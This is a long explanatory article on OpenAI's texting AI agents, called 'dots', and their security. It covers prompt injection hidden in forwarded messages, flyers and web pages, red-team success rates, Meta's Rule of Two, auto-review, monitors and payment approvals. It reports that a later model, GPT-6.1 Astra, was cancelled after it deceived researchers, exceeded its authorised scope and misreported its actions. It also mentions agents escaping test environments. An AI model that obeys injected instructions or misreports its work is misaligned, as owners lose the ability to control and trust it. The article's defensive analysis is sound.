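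The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 982 complaints of SIM swapping in 2024, with reported losses of about $26 million, down from 1,075 complaints and nearly $49 million in 2023. These figures leave out victims who never complained to the FBI, and they don't measure attacks on AI agents. Still, they suggest that SIM swaps are rare but expensive, averaging about $26,000 per complaint in 2024. Criminals have mostly used them to get into bank and cryptocurrency accounts, and a dot that can read somebody's email gives them another reason to try.

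Carriers also reassign numbers that customers give up, so the next holder could receive a dot's updates if the owner forgot to unlink the phone. OpenAI's *How to change the phone number associated with your account* states that OpenAI doesn't let people change an account's number. That article isn't about texting, but the restriction is a reason to unlink the phone from the dot before cancelling a phone contract.

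### A stranger posing as the dot

Scammers can also deceive the owner. A text from an unfamiliar number might claim to be from the owner's dot and ask for a password or login code. The scammer wouldn't control the dot, but could use the password or code to get into the owner's account.

OpenAI's page on verifying communications lists 1-800-ChatGPT as a genuine number, but it is of limited help here because the list dates from before dots could text. An unexpected text is not suspicious in itself, since dots can text first.

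An owner who is unsure whether a text came from the dot can check whether it appears in their existing conversation with it. This isn't conclusive for SMS, because scammers can sometimes fake the sender's number. On an iPhone, a green bubble in a thread that is normally blue would be a reason for suspicion. The owner can also open ChatGPT and ask the dot there whether it sent the message. The dot doesn't need the owner's ChatGPT password, so a text asking for it is almost certainly a scam.

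### When the instruction isn't the owner's

A text from the owner may include words written by someone else. A language model processes the owner's request and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no fixed barrier between them. OpenAI trains its models to give the owner's words more weight than those in an email or on a web page, but this learned tendency can fail.

In prompt injection, someone exploits that weakness by putting instructions in material an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them as if its user had written them. Three ordinary cases show how this could happen with a dot.

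- A friend sends the owner a long message about a trip, and the owner forwards it to the dot to get the dates into a calendar. The friend copied part of the message from elsewhere, and it contains a request addressed to AI assistants.
- The owner photographs a flyer for a street fair and texts it to the dot. Small print on the flyer tells assistants to do something that has nothing to do with the fair.
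- The dot is comparing prices for the owner, and one of the pages it opens contains instructions aimed at passing agents.

The owner could have read the message and the flyer before sending them, although few people read a flyer's small print. The owner would probably never see the web page. Instructions on the page also don't have to come through the texting channel, so the rule that only the owner can text the dot doesn't stop them.

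The dot can't ignore every instruction it finds in material its owner sends. A photographed flyer may ask people to email the organisers by Friday, and the owner may have sent the photo so that the dot would do that. Whether an instruction is part of the job or an attack depends on what the owner wanted.

According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation con artists use on people. Such an attack might look like a routine request from a colleague rather than a crude command to disregard instructions, and contain nothing a filter could recognise as malicious.

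### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025, almost a year before it released its rival to dots, Muse, Meta published a rule for limiting the damage from such attacks. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes prompt injection as a "fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" (large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT). Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse it, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a single session:

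- A: it can process untrustworthy input
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world

An agent that needs all three shouldn't work autonomously. It needs supervision, such as a person approving its actions or some other reliable check.

An attacker can steal data only if every step of the attack works. In Meta's example, the attacker uses a spam email to instruct an email agent to collect the private contents of an inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack fails if the agent never reads the spam, has no private data to collect, or can't send anything to the attacker.

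A dot with email connected has property A, because anyone can write to the inbox. Texting alone would be safer in this respect, since only the owner sends the texts, but forwarded messages and photos can still contain other people's words. Meta suggests that an agent could read emails only from trusted senders, such as close friends. This would protect the owner from unknown attackers, but the dot would also miss emails from new clients.

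The dot has property B. It can read old emails, which contain addresses, contracts, medical appointments and password-reset links, and it also has its memory of the owner and whatever its other plugins can reach. Nobody could steal this data through an agent that had no access to it, but such an agent would be of little use as a personal assistant.

Only property C varies. A dot with permission to send email or change a calendar has it. Riley reports that when a dot has no task and is looking for ways to help, its connections to the owner's apps are read-only, so it can't send messages or change anything through them. This removes much of the property, but maybe not all of it. OpenAI explains in an article on link safety that an agent can leak data just by opening a web address, because the address can carry private information to whoever runs the site. The owner may see nothing, since the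 request can happen in the background while an image loads.

A dot working on an email task can therefore have all three properties, and under Meta's rule it needs supervision. OpenAI provides some supervision through approvals, automatic review of sensitive actions, and monitoring. Requiring the owner to approve a draft before the dot can send it is similar to one of Meta's solutions for the email agent.

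But the rule fits a dot less well because a dot remembers things between sessions. Meta applies the limit to one session, after which an agent starts again with an empty context. A false "preference" that a dot picked up from an email on Monday could, in principle, still affect its work on Thursday. Meta also concedes that its rule is hard to apply to background processes where stopping for a person's approval is disruptive or ineffective, and dots do much of their work in the background.

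### How often attacks succeed

The most relevant measurements are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model that dots ran on at launch. OpenAI used GPT-Red, an AI system that invents attacks, to test how well the model resists instructions in third-party material. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, compared with 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but small failure rates add up for an agent that reads all day. If each attack had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attacks would succeed is about 19%. Real attacks aren't independent, so this is only an illustration. OpenAI had also trained the model against attacks from the same kind of system it used for the test, so the model may do worse against an unfamiliar attacker.

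In one OpenAI test with simulated email, each run delivered 500 messages to a dot, including 166 attacks meant to make it reveal private information, forward mail or divert payments. GPT-Red had information about which tools the dot had and when the dot was supposed to ask for confirmation. None of the 16,600 attack emails sent across 100 runs succeeded. In the runs that OpenAI inspected, the dots commonly flagged suspicious requests and either told the user or asked the user about them.

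In a second test, GPT-Red kept rewriting a single email in response to what the dot did. It made 2,638 valid attempts in 100 separate chains, and again none succeeded. Attempts within a chain build on each other, so it is safer to estimate the success rate from the number of chains. By a common rule of thumb, zero successes in 100 independent trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3%. A persistent attacker could therefore have a small chance of success that this test had too few chains to reveal.

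These are the most relevant figures for a dot with email. They are less relevant to texting because OpenAI reported them a month before the texting preview, and the attacks came through email, not forwarded texts or photographed flyers. A dot that moved to another model would also need new tests.

Gray Swan, a company that specialises in testing AI systems by attacking them, provides a harder test from outside OpenAI. Its benchmark has 1,810 attacks chosen from public competitions in 2026 and covers coding, using a computer and calling other software tools. The attacks are meant to cause harms such as stolen or destroyed data and unauthorised payments. An attacker with 15 tries at a scenario had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6 Astra, and a 27.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol.

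The one-in-twelve figure comes from repeated attempts with attacks that Gray Swan had selected, and it measures the model without the approvals that a dot adds, so it doesn't mean that one malicious email in twelve can take over a dot. It does show that the near-perfect scores in OpenAI's own tests depend on which attacks OpenAI tried. Gray Swan worked with OpenAI, and the results appear in OpenAI's report, but the attacks came from outside OpenAI. This makes the figure a better guide than OpenAI's own tests to what a skilled attacker could do to the model.

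A 2025 government test is more independent but also more dated. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, an earlier OpenAI product that could also browse and act for a user. According to brainai-pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account, CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities, and its demonstration attack got past the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day, so the 50% rate is weak evidence about a dot today. Still, outside experts found a serious vulnerability that OpenAI had missed, in a finished product and not just in a model.

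### OpenAI's defences and its critics

According to OpenAI's overview of prompt injection, the company trains its models to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted ones, runs automated systems that look for and block attacks, and adds protections such as link checks and sandboxing, which limits what a program can reach. Each layer is meant to catch some of the attacks that the others miss.

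One layer of protection is rarely enough. For example, an agent that is allowed to open only well-known websites can still end up on an attacker's site if only the first address of a link is checked, because many legitimate sites forward visitors to other addresses.

The security blog mbgsec welcomed Meta's rule as a sign that "hard boundaries" were becoming popular. A hard boundary limits what an agent can do whether or not the model notices an attack, for example by giving it no way to send email. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) complained that AI labs and app developers had until recently said prompt injection could be fixed, and that some people at OpenAI and Anthropic still said so.

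OpenAI's published position is more cautious than that. It calls resistance to these attacks "a hard, open problem" and expects attackers to keep developing new ones. OpenAI therefore agrees with Meta on the basic point, and they differ more over what to do in the meantime. Meta would remove one of the three properties wherever possible and involve a person where it isn't. OpenAI lets a dot have all three and relies more on the model's resistance, with approvals for the actions that matter most. The test results make this choice easier to defend than it would have been a year earlier, before GPT-6 Astra existed. But it still offers weaker protection than a hard boundary, such as removing an agent's ability to send email, which prevents leaks by email however clever the attack.

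Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and that its rule doesn't prevent lesser harms, such as false information in an agent's answer. For example, a malicious page that can't make a dot send money might still make it text its owner a wrong price or a false warning, and the owner would have little reason to doubt it.

Before the launch, OpenAI also had people attack dots by hand, posing as colleagues, online marketplaces or other AI agents. OpenAI reports that dots resisted hidden instructions and malicious attachments, and that every attempt to get data sent from an openai.com address to a Gmail account failed. The testers did find weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI then changed the confirmation rules, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested, including some in which the user had told the dot never to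 ask permission.

Some flaws remained at launch. OpenAI wrote that it was continuing to "address known vulnerabilities", but didn't describe them. It considered the launch justified because the attacks usually needed a lot of preparation and were often hard to reproduce. They also needed either advanced techniques that combined several channels or a user who had given the dot very permissive instructions. An owner can't do much about the advanced techniques, but can avoid permissive instructions, such as texting the dot to deal with the whole inbox and do whatever the emails ask.

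## What a dot may do without asking, and how approval works

How much a dot does without asking depends on its owner's rules and on OpenAI's own checks. When a dot is about to send an email, for instance, the owner's rules apply first. If the dot found the work itself, a read-only limit also applies. An automatic review then checks the proposed action, and a monitor can interrupt the dot at any stage.

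### The owner's rules

In its safety post on dots, OpenAI calls an owner's standing preferences Custom Rules. An owner might let the dot accept calendar invitations from colleagues but require it to ask before emailing a client. A rule works best when it names an action the dot can recognise, because a rule like "Ask before doing anything important" leaves the dot to decide what is important.

ChatGPT also has permission settings for connected apps. Under "Always ask", it asks before reading an app's information or changing anything there, while "Allow read actions" lets it read without asking. OpenAI describes these as settings for ChatGPT in general, and the choices vary with the account and the app. "Always ask" would be nearly unworkable for a dot that watches an inbox all day, because it would need approval each time it read the inbox.

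Some permissions last longer than the owner may expect. Since 2 December, a dot has been able to sign in to websites with the owner's saved logins. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the owner checks the site's address and approves the login once, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the owner clears the cookies. If an owner approves an airline login on Monday to check a booking, the dot may still have access to the account on Thursday. OpenAI says that with 1Password, a password manager, the AI model never sees the password, but a signed-in dot can still use the account. Owners can use the "Cloud browser" section of ChatGPT's settings to limit which websites the dot may open.

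An owner can also tell a dot never to ask permission. OpenAI tested that instruction before launch and changed its confirmation rules partly as a result, which suggests that a dot still asks for some confirmations regardless of the owner's instructions.

### When the dot finds its own work

A dot can look for ways to help without having a task, which OpenAI calls proactive research. This research is read-only, so the dot can notice a clash in the calendar but can't move either meeting.

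The dot can still prepare something for the owner to consider, as it did with the unbilled invoice Riley describes. Once the owner replies, the dot presumably has a task, and the read-only limit no longer applies. A one-word reply may therefore give the dot permission to change things in the owner's apps.

### Auto-review

Riley reports that actions must pass an automatic check called auto-review if they could affect the owner's accounts or share information. OpenAI had already used that name for a Codex feature, which it has explained in more detail.

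Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. When a step would cross that limit, Codex asks for permission, and a second Codex agent assesses the request. According to OpenAI's alignment blog, the second agent considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. OpenAI separates the two roles because it optimises the main agent to complete the task, which may make that agent too ready to accept a risky shortcut.

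If auto-review works similarly for dots, it might stop a dot that was arranging a hotel stay from emailing the hotel a scan of its owner's passport. The reviewer would have to judge whether the owner's request for a room covers sending an identity document. When the reviewer refuses an action in Codex, the main agent often finds a safer way to continue, so a dot might send only the booking reference.

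The owner might not hear about any of this. In auto-review, software decides whether to allow an action instead of asking the owner, so an action that passes doesn't necessarily have the owner's approval. In its guide to permissions in the desktop app, OpenAI warns that "Auto-review can make mistakes". The reviewer is itself a language model, so a prompt injection that misleads the dot might mislead the reviewer too.

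### The monitor

A separate monitoring system can pause or stop a dot over a safety concern. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it said the model came with extra monitoring for cases where an agent may have misread its instructions. According to the release notes, the conversation may then pause or stop so the user can review it and decide how to proceed.

The monitor checks work in progress, so it might act only after the dot has taken a step. If it pauses a dot halfway through sending twenty emails, the first ten have already gone out. A pause may also confuse someone who uses the dot only by text, because a paused dot could look the same in the thread as one that is still working.

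### Paying with ChatGPT Wallet

Paying with ChatGPT Wallet requires the strictest approval of anything a dot does. The owner saves a card once. Before each payment, they see the merchant, items, total and chosen card, then pass a biometric check, according to OpenAI's *Note de lansare* (2026), the Romanian edition of its release notes.

Pogorelec (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that the card network issues a substitute card number, with its own security code and expiry date, only after that. The charge goes to the real card, but neither the dot nor the shop sees that card's details. A shop that leaks its customers' card data would therefore leak only the substitute.

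OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes the product as the first wallet that lets agents pay without access to the real card details and requires a security check for every purchase. A dot gets a substitute card number only after its owner has seen the total and passed the check, so a dot that misunderstood its owner or followed a stranger's instruction would still have no number to pay with before then.

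That protection covers only payments made through Wallet. A dot that has signed in to an airline or online shop account might be able to order with a card saved there. OpenAI promises that the browser in ChatGPT Work always asks for confirmation before a reservation or payment, and dots may well follow the same rule, but that confirmation doesn't necessarily involve a face or fingerprint check.

### Can an owner approve something by text alone?

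An owner can ask for a Wallet purchase by text but can't approve it that way, because a text message can't run a Face ID check. The owner has to complete the payment on a screen that can, most likely in the ChatGPT app.

It's less certain whether owners can approve other actions by text, because OpenAI's October release note on texting doesn't cover approvals. Dots send their owners questions as well as progress updates, and it would be odd if a dot could ask by text whether to send an invoice but couldn't accept "yes, send the invoice" as approval. Approving a saved login by text seems less likely, since the owner has to check the website's address and agree to the use of a particular login.

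Most likely, owners can give simple approvals by text but must open ChatGPT for payments and perhaps for logins. If so, anyone holding the owner's unlocked phone could also give those simple approvals.

### Two flights and an "ok"

Suppose a dot texts its owner about a trip on Friday. It has found a one-stop flight at 6.15 am for $310 and a nonstop at 9.40 am for $345, and it asks whether to book. The owner, walking into a meeting, texts "ok".

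A reply of "ok" settles none of the four things that an adequate approval settles. The owner may have meant the cheaper flight, the nonstop, or only that the message had arrived.

| What the approval must fix | What "ok" leaves open | Words that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Whether to book, hold the fare or keep watching it | "Book" |
| Object | Which flight, for whom and with what luggage | "the 9.40 nonstop on Friday for me, no checked bag" |
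| Price | $310, $345 or whatever the fare is at checkout | "for $345 in total, no more" |
| Time limit | Whether the answer still holds this evening | "if you can do it by 6 pm" |

Few people would text all of that, but the dot can include most of the details in its proposal. If it had proposed only the nonstop, with the total and a deadline, "ok" would have been enough to approve it. Instead, it put two offers into a yes-or-no question, so "ok" doesn't show which one the user wants. In a busy thread, "ok" could also be the answer to an earlier question, such as one about a dinner reservation.

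The owner's rules probably wouldn't prevent the problem. A rule requiring the dot to ask before buying anything seems satisfied, because the dot asked and the owner replied. The read-only limit no longer applies if the dot treats the reply as a task. Ideally, the dot itself notices the problem and asks which flight the owner wants, which takes one more text.

If the dot doesn't notice, auto-review might, provided it weighs the owner's intent as the Codex version does. A careful reviewer would see that nothing in the thread shows the owner choosing the $345 flight. But a reviewer concerned mainly with serious harm might let it through, because the owner plainly wanted a flight and the difference is only $35. The monitor for misread instructions looks for this kind of mistake, but it might not find this one until after the dot had booked.

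Wallet is the most dependable check here. It would show the owner one flight and one total, so an owner who had meant the $310 flight could refuse. The owner would also see that the fare had risen to $372 during the meeting. Because the owner confirms just before the payment, an earlier "ok" can't authorise a price that has since changed.

If the dot had instead offered two draft replies to a client, one accepting a deadline and one refusing it, the owner's "ok" would not bring up a Wallet screen, because there would be no payment. Only the dot's own judgement, auto-review and the monitor could stop the wrong email from being sent, and that email could do far more damage than an extra $35. An owner therefore has more reason to be precise by text when no money is involved.

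### Approval fatigue

Asking for approval more often can backfire, because people stop reading questions that come too often. OpenAI saw this among its own staff when they used Codex. According to Claw Times, some switched to full access, which removes the sandbox. Others wrote rules that allowed whole categories of commands, or approved actions without understanding them. All three weakened the protection that approval requests were meant to provide.

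OpenAI reports that with auto-review, Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than when users approved requests manually. Most actions ran inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The automated reviewer approved around 99% of the small fraction sent to it.

The second figure helps explain why fatigue sets in. If the reviewer was usually right, about 99 in every 100 requests deserved approval. A person who stopped reading and approved everything would have been right about as often, and would have had little reason to change until a bad request did harm.

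These figures come from OpenAI's work on Codex, its coding tool. They measure how often people were interrupted, not how much attention they paid, or how many harmful requests were approved by tired people or by the reviewer. OpenAI says auto-review still catches "many of the actions humans would want stopped", which is a more modest claim than catching most of them. A developer using Codex may also see dozens of similar commands in an afternoon, while a dot's owner might get a handful of questions about quite different matters, which should be easier to take seriously.

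Texting probably removes some of that advantage. The question arrives among messages from friends, often while the owner is doing something else, and the owner can answer it with two letters. Opening ChatGPT to approve something takes more effort, but it gives the owner a moment to look at the request. Owners can save their attention by letting the dot act without asking when the action is easy to undo, such as adding a calendar entry, and requiring it to ask before it sends, deletes, signs or pays.

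*OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to be able to delegate purchases over time, which would loosen the strictest check. An owner might then approve a budget once instead of approving each order. That would reduce approval fatigue, but a single careless approval would cover much more, so its price and time limits would matter more.

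### What the dot says it did

Users approve an action before the dot takes it. Afterwards, they can't tell from a text such as "Done, I've booked the 9.40" alone whether the dot booked that flight, booked a different one or failed at the last step.

Some false reports would be honest mistakes. OpenAI warns that approving a purchase in Wallet doesn't confirm the order and tells users to check for the merchant's confirmation. Pogorelec points out that fraud systems built to stop automated checkouts may decline a dot's purchase or cancel it later. A dot could text "booked" shortly before the airline cancels the ticket.

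Deception is a more serious possibility, and it was one of the reasons OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites *The New York Times* for the same decision and says the model fell short of safety standards.

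The people GPT-6.1 Astra misled were not OpenAI's customers, because the public never had access to the model. Newton's report on dots described it as deceiving users.

Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at OpenAI, gave the most specific explanation. She said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised, and the other tested whether it accurately reported its actions. A person who manages a dot by text depends on both, because approvals mean less if the agent exceeds its scope, and the excess is hard to discover if the agent misreports what it did.

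In *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, a short summary of the *Journal*'s report, Davis (2026) writes that OpenAI responded by investigating the failures and strengthening its monitoring and guardrails. The company also planned to keep using the same base model for research.

Jain's comparison implies that GPT-6 Astra, the model that dots ran on at launch, did better on both evaluations. This is somewhat reassuring, and the cancellation is evidence that OpenAI will give up a more capable model over this kind of failure. But GPT-6 Astra could have done better than GPT-6.1 Astra and still misreport its work fairly often. The extra monitoring that OpenAI announced with GPT-6 Astra may not catch this, since its stated purpose is to find misread instructions, and an agent can understand an instruction but still give a false account of carrying it out.

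### Checking the work

The best evidence about a task comes from a source other than the dot. The owner can look up a flight booking on the airline's website, read an email's exact words and recipient in the sent folder, and see on the card statement whether a refund arrived. Owners should check these sources themselves, because asking the dot to check them only produces another report from the dot.

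When no outside record exists, the owner can open the dot's cloud computer and look at its files and browser to check work in progress, such as a form the dot says it has half finished. The activity view is quicker and can show tasks that the dot never mentioned by text, but only a shop can confirm that it accepted an order. Ortiz reports that owners can also stop a task from the activity view.

The owner has to leave the text thread to make any of these checks, and doing so after every errand would mean the dot saved little time. The owner can skip them for a restaurant suggestion, because a wrong one will soon become obvious. A missed tax payment may stay hidden for months, so it is worth checking the tax office's own record on the day the dot texts that it has paid.

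## When a dot sends the first message

An unprompted message is one that a dot sends when its owner hasn't just written to it. It may be an alert the owner asked for, a question about work in progress, or a suggestion nobody requested. All three make the phone buzz the same way, but the dot can be much surer that its owner wants a requested alert than an unrequested suggestion.

### Alerts, questions and suggestions

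A dot sends an alert because the user asked for it. Dana, the studio owner in the earlier example, named a projector and a price, so she had already decided that the news was worth a text. But a user may no longer need an alert by the time it arrives. If Dana had bought a projector elsewhere on Tuesday and forgotten about the price watch, Wednesday's text would have been a nuisance.

A dot texts its owner a question when it can't finish a job alone, for example when it doesn't know which of two flights to book. The owner gave it the job and can expect to hear about it, but will have less patience with a question whose answer is in the calendar.

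A dot can make suggestions without being asked. In its December post, OpenAI describes a dot noticing an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal, or noticing a clash at a volunteer event the owner is organising. The dot has to infer from its memory and connected apps that the owner would care.

Of the messages a dot might send first by text, OpenAI has described alerts most clearly. In both of Sood's examples, the owner asks the dot to watch a product's price or help plan a trip, and the dot texts when something changes. A question about the trip would probably count as an update too. It is less clear whether dots will text suggestions. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* (2026) promotes suggestions for dots in general, promising finished work "sometimes before you even think to ask", but the texting announcement promises only relevant updates. A higher internet bill might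 well qualify as one, so owners may get suggestions by text.

### When a text is worth the interruption

Suppose a dot has just noticed the higher bill. Let B be what a text about it is worth to an owner who wants it, C what it costs an owner who doesn't, and p the chance that the owner wants it. If silence counts as zero, the text is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average. That is positive when

p > C / (B + C)

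With B at 10 and C at 1, the dot should send the text if the chance is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If C rises to 5, the threshold rises to 33%. B must include any loss the owner avoids by hearing in time, so news of a cancelled flight can justify waking somebody at 3 am, while news of a cheaper projector can't.

The 9% threshold is more permissive than it looks. If every text a dot sent were exactly at that threshold, its owner would get ten unwanted texts for every wanted one, and the formula would still come out even. Few people would put up with that. The formula treats each message separately, but annoyance builds up. After six pointless texts, an owner may mute the thread and miss a valuable seventh.

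Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set out the underlying idea in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), a paper about programs in which either the person or the software can take the next step. His example, LookOut, examined the email a user had open in Outlook and estimated how likely the user was to want help scheduling a meeting. It then compared the expected value of helping with that of doing nothing. Horvitz gave each option one value if the user wanted help and another if the user didn't, so the formula above is a simplification. LookOut could also ask whether the user wanted help when the probability was neither high nor low. It delayed its offers to give people time to read the email.

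A text probably has a higher C than a notification from the ChatGPT app. It arrives alongside messages from family and friends, so an owner waiting to hear from a babysitter has to check it. A text also seems to call for a reply. The owner can mute the dot's thread, but that silences urgent alerts too. Texts may also have a higher B, because the owner sees them sooner and can reply right away. But the speed helps only with news that can't wait, and the higher C applies to every unwanted text.

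A dot can also send its owner a notification through the app instead of texting or staying silent. Suppose a text has a B of 10 and a C of 5, while an app notification, which the owner may not see for hours, has a B of 6 and a C of 1. The notification is worth sending when p is above 1/7, or about 14%. The text is better than the notification only when 15p − 5 is greater than 7p − 1, which means p must be above 50%. Having the app as an option therefore raises the threshold for sending a text from 33% to 50%, so a suggestion with a 40% chance of being welcome should go through the app.

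Pulse, OpenAI's earlier product for personalised updates, avoided much of this problem by sending updates together. Adam Fry, who led the work on it, told Platformer that Pulse works in the background and turns the results into "a set of insights and updates for you each day". A daily set interrupts the user only once, but it doesn't work for urgent updates, such as a fare that expires at noon.

The formula also assumes that B and C are the owner's. Newton (2026), in *OpenAI connects the Dots*, notes that Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, and he expects Meta to give a team the job of increasing those transactions. Meta would then benefit from a message that leads to a purchase, even if the user could have done without the message. OpenAI charges a subscription for dots, so it doesn't have that incentive, but it still has a reason to remind subscribers what they are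 paying for.

Sometimes the news in a dot's message matters most to someone other than its owner. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026), a post on the blog of a company that sells workflow software, gives the example of a vendor's email with a new renewal date, which has to reach the people who will act on it. The dot's owner would have to pass the news on.

### An experiment with unrequested help

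In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro, Arawjo and colleagues (2025) tested unrequested help on 18 programmers, who each used three versions of an AI coding assistant. One version responded only to prompts. Another followed what the programmer was doing in the code editor and offered help on its own initiative. The third also took the initiative, but it showed signs of its presence on screen and gave people more help keeping track of the context of each exchange.

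Programmers worked more efficiently when the assistant took the initiative than when it waited for a prompt, but it also disrupted their work. The added signs of presence and context reduced the disruption and made the programmers more aware of what the assistant was doing. The researchers also found trade-offs in the programmers' control, sense of owning the code and understanding of it.

Eighteen programmers is a small sample, and programming differs from running a household. The programmers were also already working on the task when the help appeared, while a dot's text may reach someone who is driving or putting a child to bed. The disruption therefore seems more likely to carry over to texting than the gain in efficiency. The remedy that worked in the experiment is also largely missing from a text thread, where the owner sees nothing of the dot's work until a message arrives. Activity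 View offers something similar, but owners have to open ChatGPT to see it.

### What reviewers found

Newton had used his dot for only a couple of hours when he published his column, a month before texting began. He talked to it in ChatGPT while he wrote, much as he would message a colleague. The dot asked him enough questions to answer all but two of the insurance broker's queries. It also had good ideas, but only after he asked what else they should do. It then drafted a meeting agenda from a transcript, prepared notes for a panel he was moderating and, with his permission, emailed his speaking agent about a possible clash in November. He estimated that he got about two hours of work done with 15 minutes of effort, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*. Because Newton invited the suggestions, his test provides little evidence about whether a dot chooses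 good moments to interrupt.

*Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026), from the newsletter Every, gives the best example of a well-judged interruption. Shipper had tried a dot for several days before the launch, by typing and by phone call, since texting was not yet available. While he was rescheduling a flight, the dot warned him that the new time would clash with a meeting request in Slack that he hadn't read. The rule above made this an easy decision, because he almost certainly wanted to know, a mistake would have been expensive, and the warning hardly interrupted him when he was already dealing with the flight. The dot also filtered his email and Slack requests so that he could sort through them without opening his inbox.

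But Shipper found the dot too buggy to recommend. He had frequent trouble with permissions, messages went missing, and the dot often failed to connect to the browser inside the app. He and the dot both got confused about where it should be working. He advised most people to wait a week or two for fixes. The missing messages are the most worrying fault for anyone who relies on price alerts, because they can't tell whether an alert was lost or the price hasn't dropped.

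John Voorhees of the Apple news site MacStories had a better experience with permissions when he used a dot in the ChatGPT app in the days after the launch. In *OpenAI's Dots*, he writes that it asked for access one request at a time, as tasks required, and that the requests felt natural and never like "annoying interruptions". The two men may have encountered different bugs or given their dots different work. Voorhees's main complaint about messages was that everything landed in one long conversation that he couldn't search. He moved larger projects into separate Codex threads and left the dot to manage them. Texting could make old messages easier to find, since phones can search their own threads, but alerts, questions and suggestions would still be mixed together.

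Only one of these reviewers wrote after texting arrived. In *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots*, written for Android Authority, Radochia (2026) asked both agents to search eBay for old electronics, scan his email for anything important and plan a drive to Florida. The dot matched Muse on the eBay and email jobs. Its travel plan differed from Muse's, but it found a sensible route and hotels. He judged the dot more versatile because it also had information about his Codex projects and could manage them. He still chose Muse for now, largely because it was free and dots were not yet available on the cheaper Plus plan.

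Radochia liked being able to reach the dot over RCS, but he doesn't describe doing any task by text. He reports that Muse lets him set how often it searches and messages him, so that it doesn't "spam" him with alerts. A dot's owner could try to get the same result with a Custom Rule, such as one asking the dot to text only about travel and keep everything else in the app.

None of these tests shows how often a dot sends an unwanted text. To find out, researchers would have to record, over weeks, every unprompted text an owner received, whether the owner wanted it, and which events the dot should have mentioned but didn't.

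### A furry character among one's contacts

One worry is that having a named, furry character among their contacts will lead people to trust the dot's work more than its record justifies and stop checking it.

Several critics dislike the look. Newton found it more "cutesy" and juvenile than he would choose for a product that requests access to a bank account. The analyst Benedict Evans complained of "childish anthropomorphism" in the launch video. Wright (2026), in *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid*, suspects that the sweet name and appearance are meant to counter the reputation OpenAI's agents gained when they recently escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations. If so, the character could make people less cautious when they have reason to be careful. None of the three measured whether the design makes owners check less.

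But a friendly character may help people delegate who otherwise wouldn't. Radochia (2026), in *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, had been slow to take up AI and credits Muse with putting him at ease at once. He was greeted by its mascot instead of an "intimidating blank page", and he felt no need to study how to write prompts. Singh (2026), in *5 AI apps you should use instead of Meta Muse*, says the fluffy mascot makes people want to use Muse more. Wanting to use an assistant more helps people delegate, but it is also how over-reliance would begin.

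Radochia's behaviour suggests that affection and caution can coexist. He bought a few things on eBay because Muse recommended them, but he wouldn't trust it to complete a hotel booking. Shipper got into the habit of using his dot, Boo, even though it kept failing him. He doesn't attribute the habit to Boo's character, and the convenience of having one assistant that could reach his email and Slack may explain it just as well.

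A larger study suggests that heavy use is a bigger concern than personality. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging one. The voices at first seemed to leave people less emotionally dependent than text did, but that advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. Heavy users who talked about impersonal subjects also tended to be more dependent, and most of a dot's errands are impersonal.

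The study measured emotional dependence, not whether people fail to check a flight booking, and it tested voices rather than furry faces. The link with daily use is a correlation, and lonely people may have chosen to talk more. Still, the study gives little support to the idea that a livelier personality is harmful in itself.

A charming character doesn't make up for an assistant's bad interruptions. Microsoft's animated paperclip, Clippy, became notorious for offering Office users help they didn't want, and Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001. *OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy* (Siegler, 2026) compares the dots to a more recent Microsoft failure, the blob-like face of its Copilot assistant.

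On this evidence, the character probably makes it easier to start delegating, at least for people like Radochia. The claim that it causes over-reliance is plausible but untested. Frequent unprompted texts seem the greater risk, because each one draws the owner back into the conversation whatever the dot looks like. Owners who want a reminder that they are texting software can choose a dot without fur, because Newton found that a dot can also be a plain coloured ring called "Dot".

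## Which messaging apps admit AI agents

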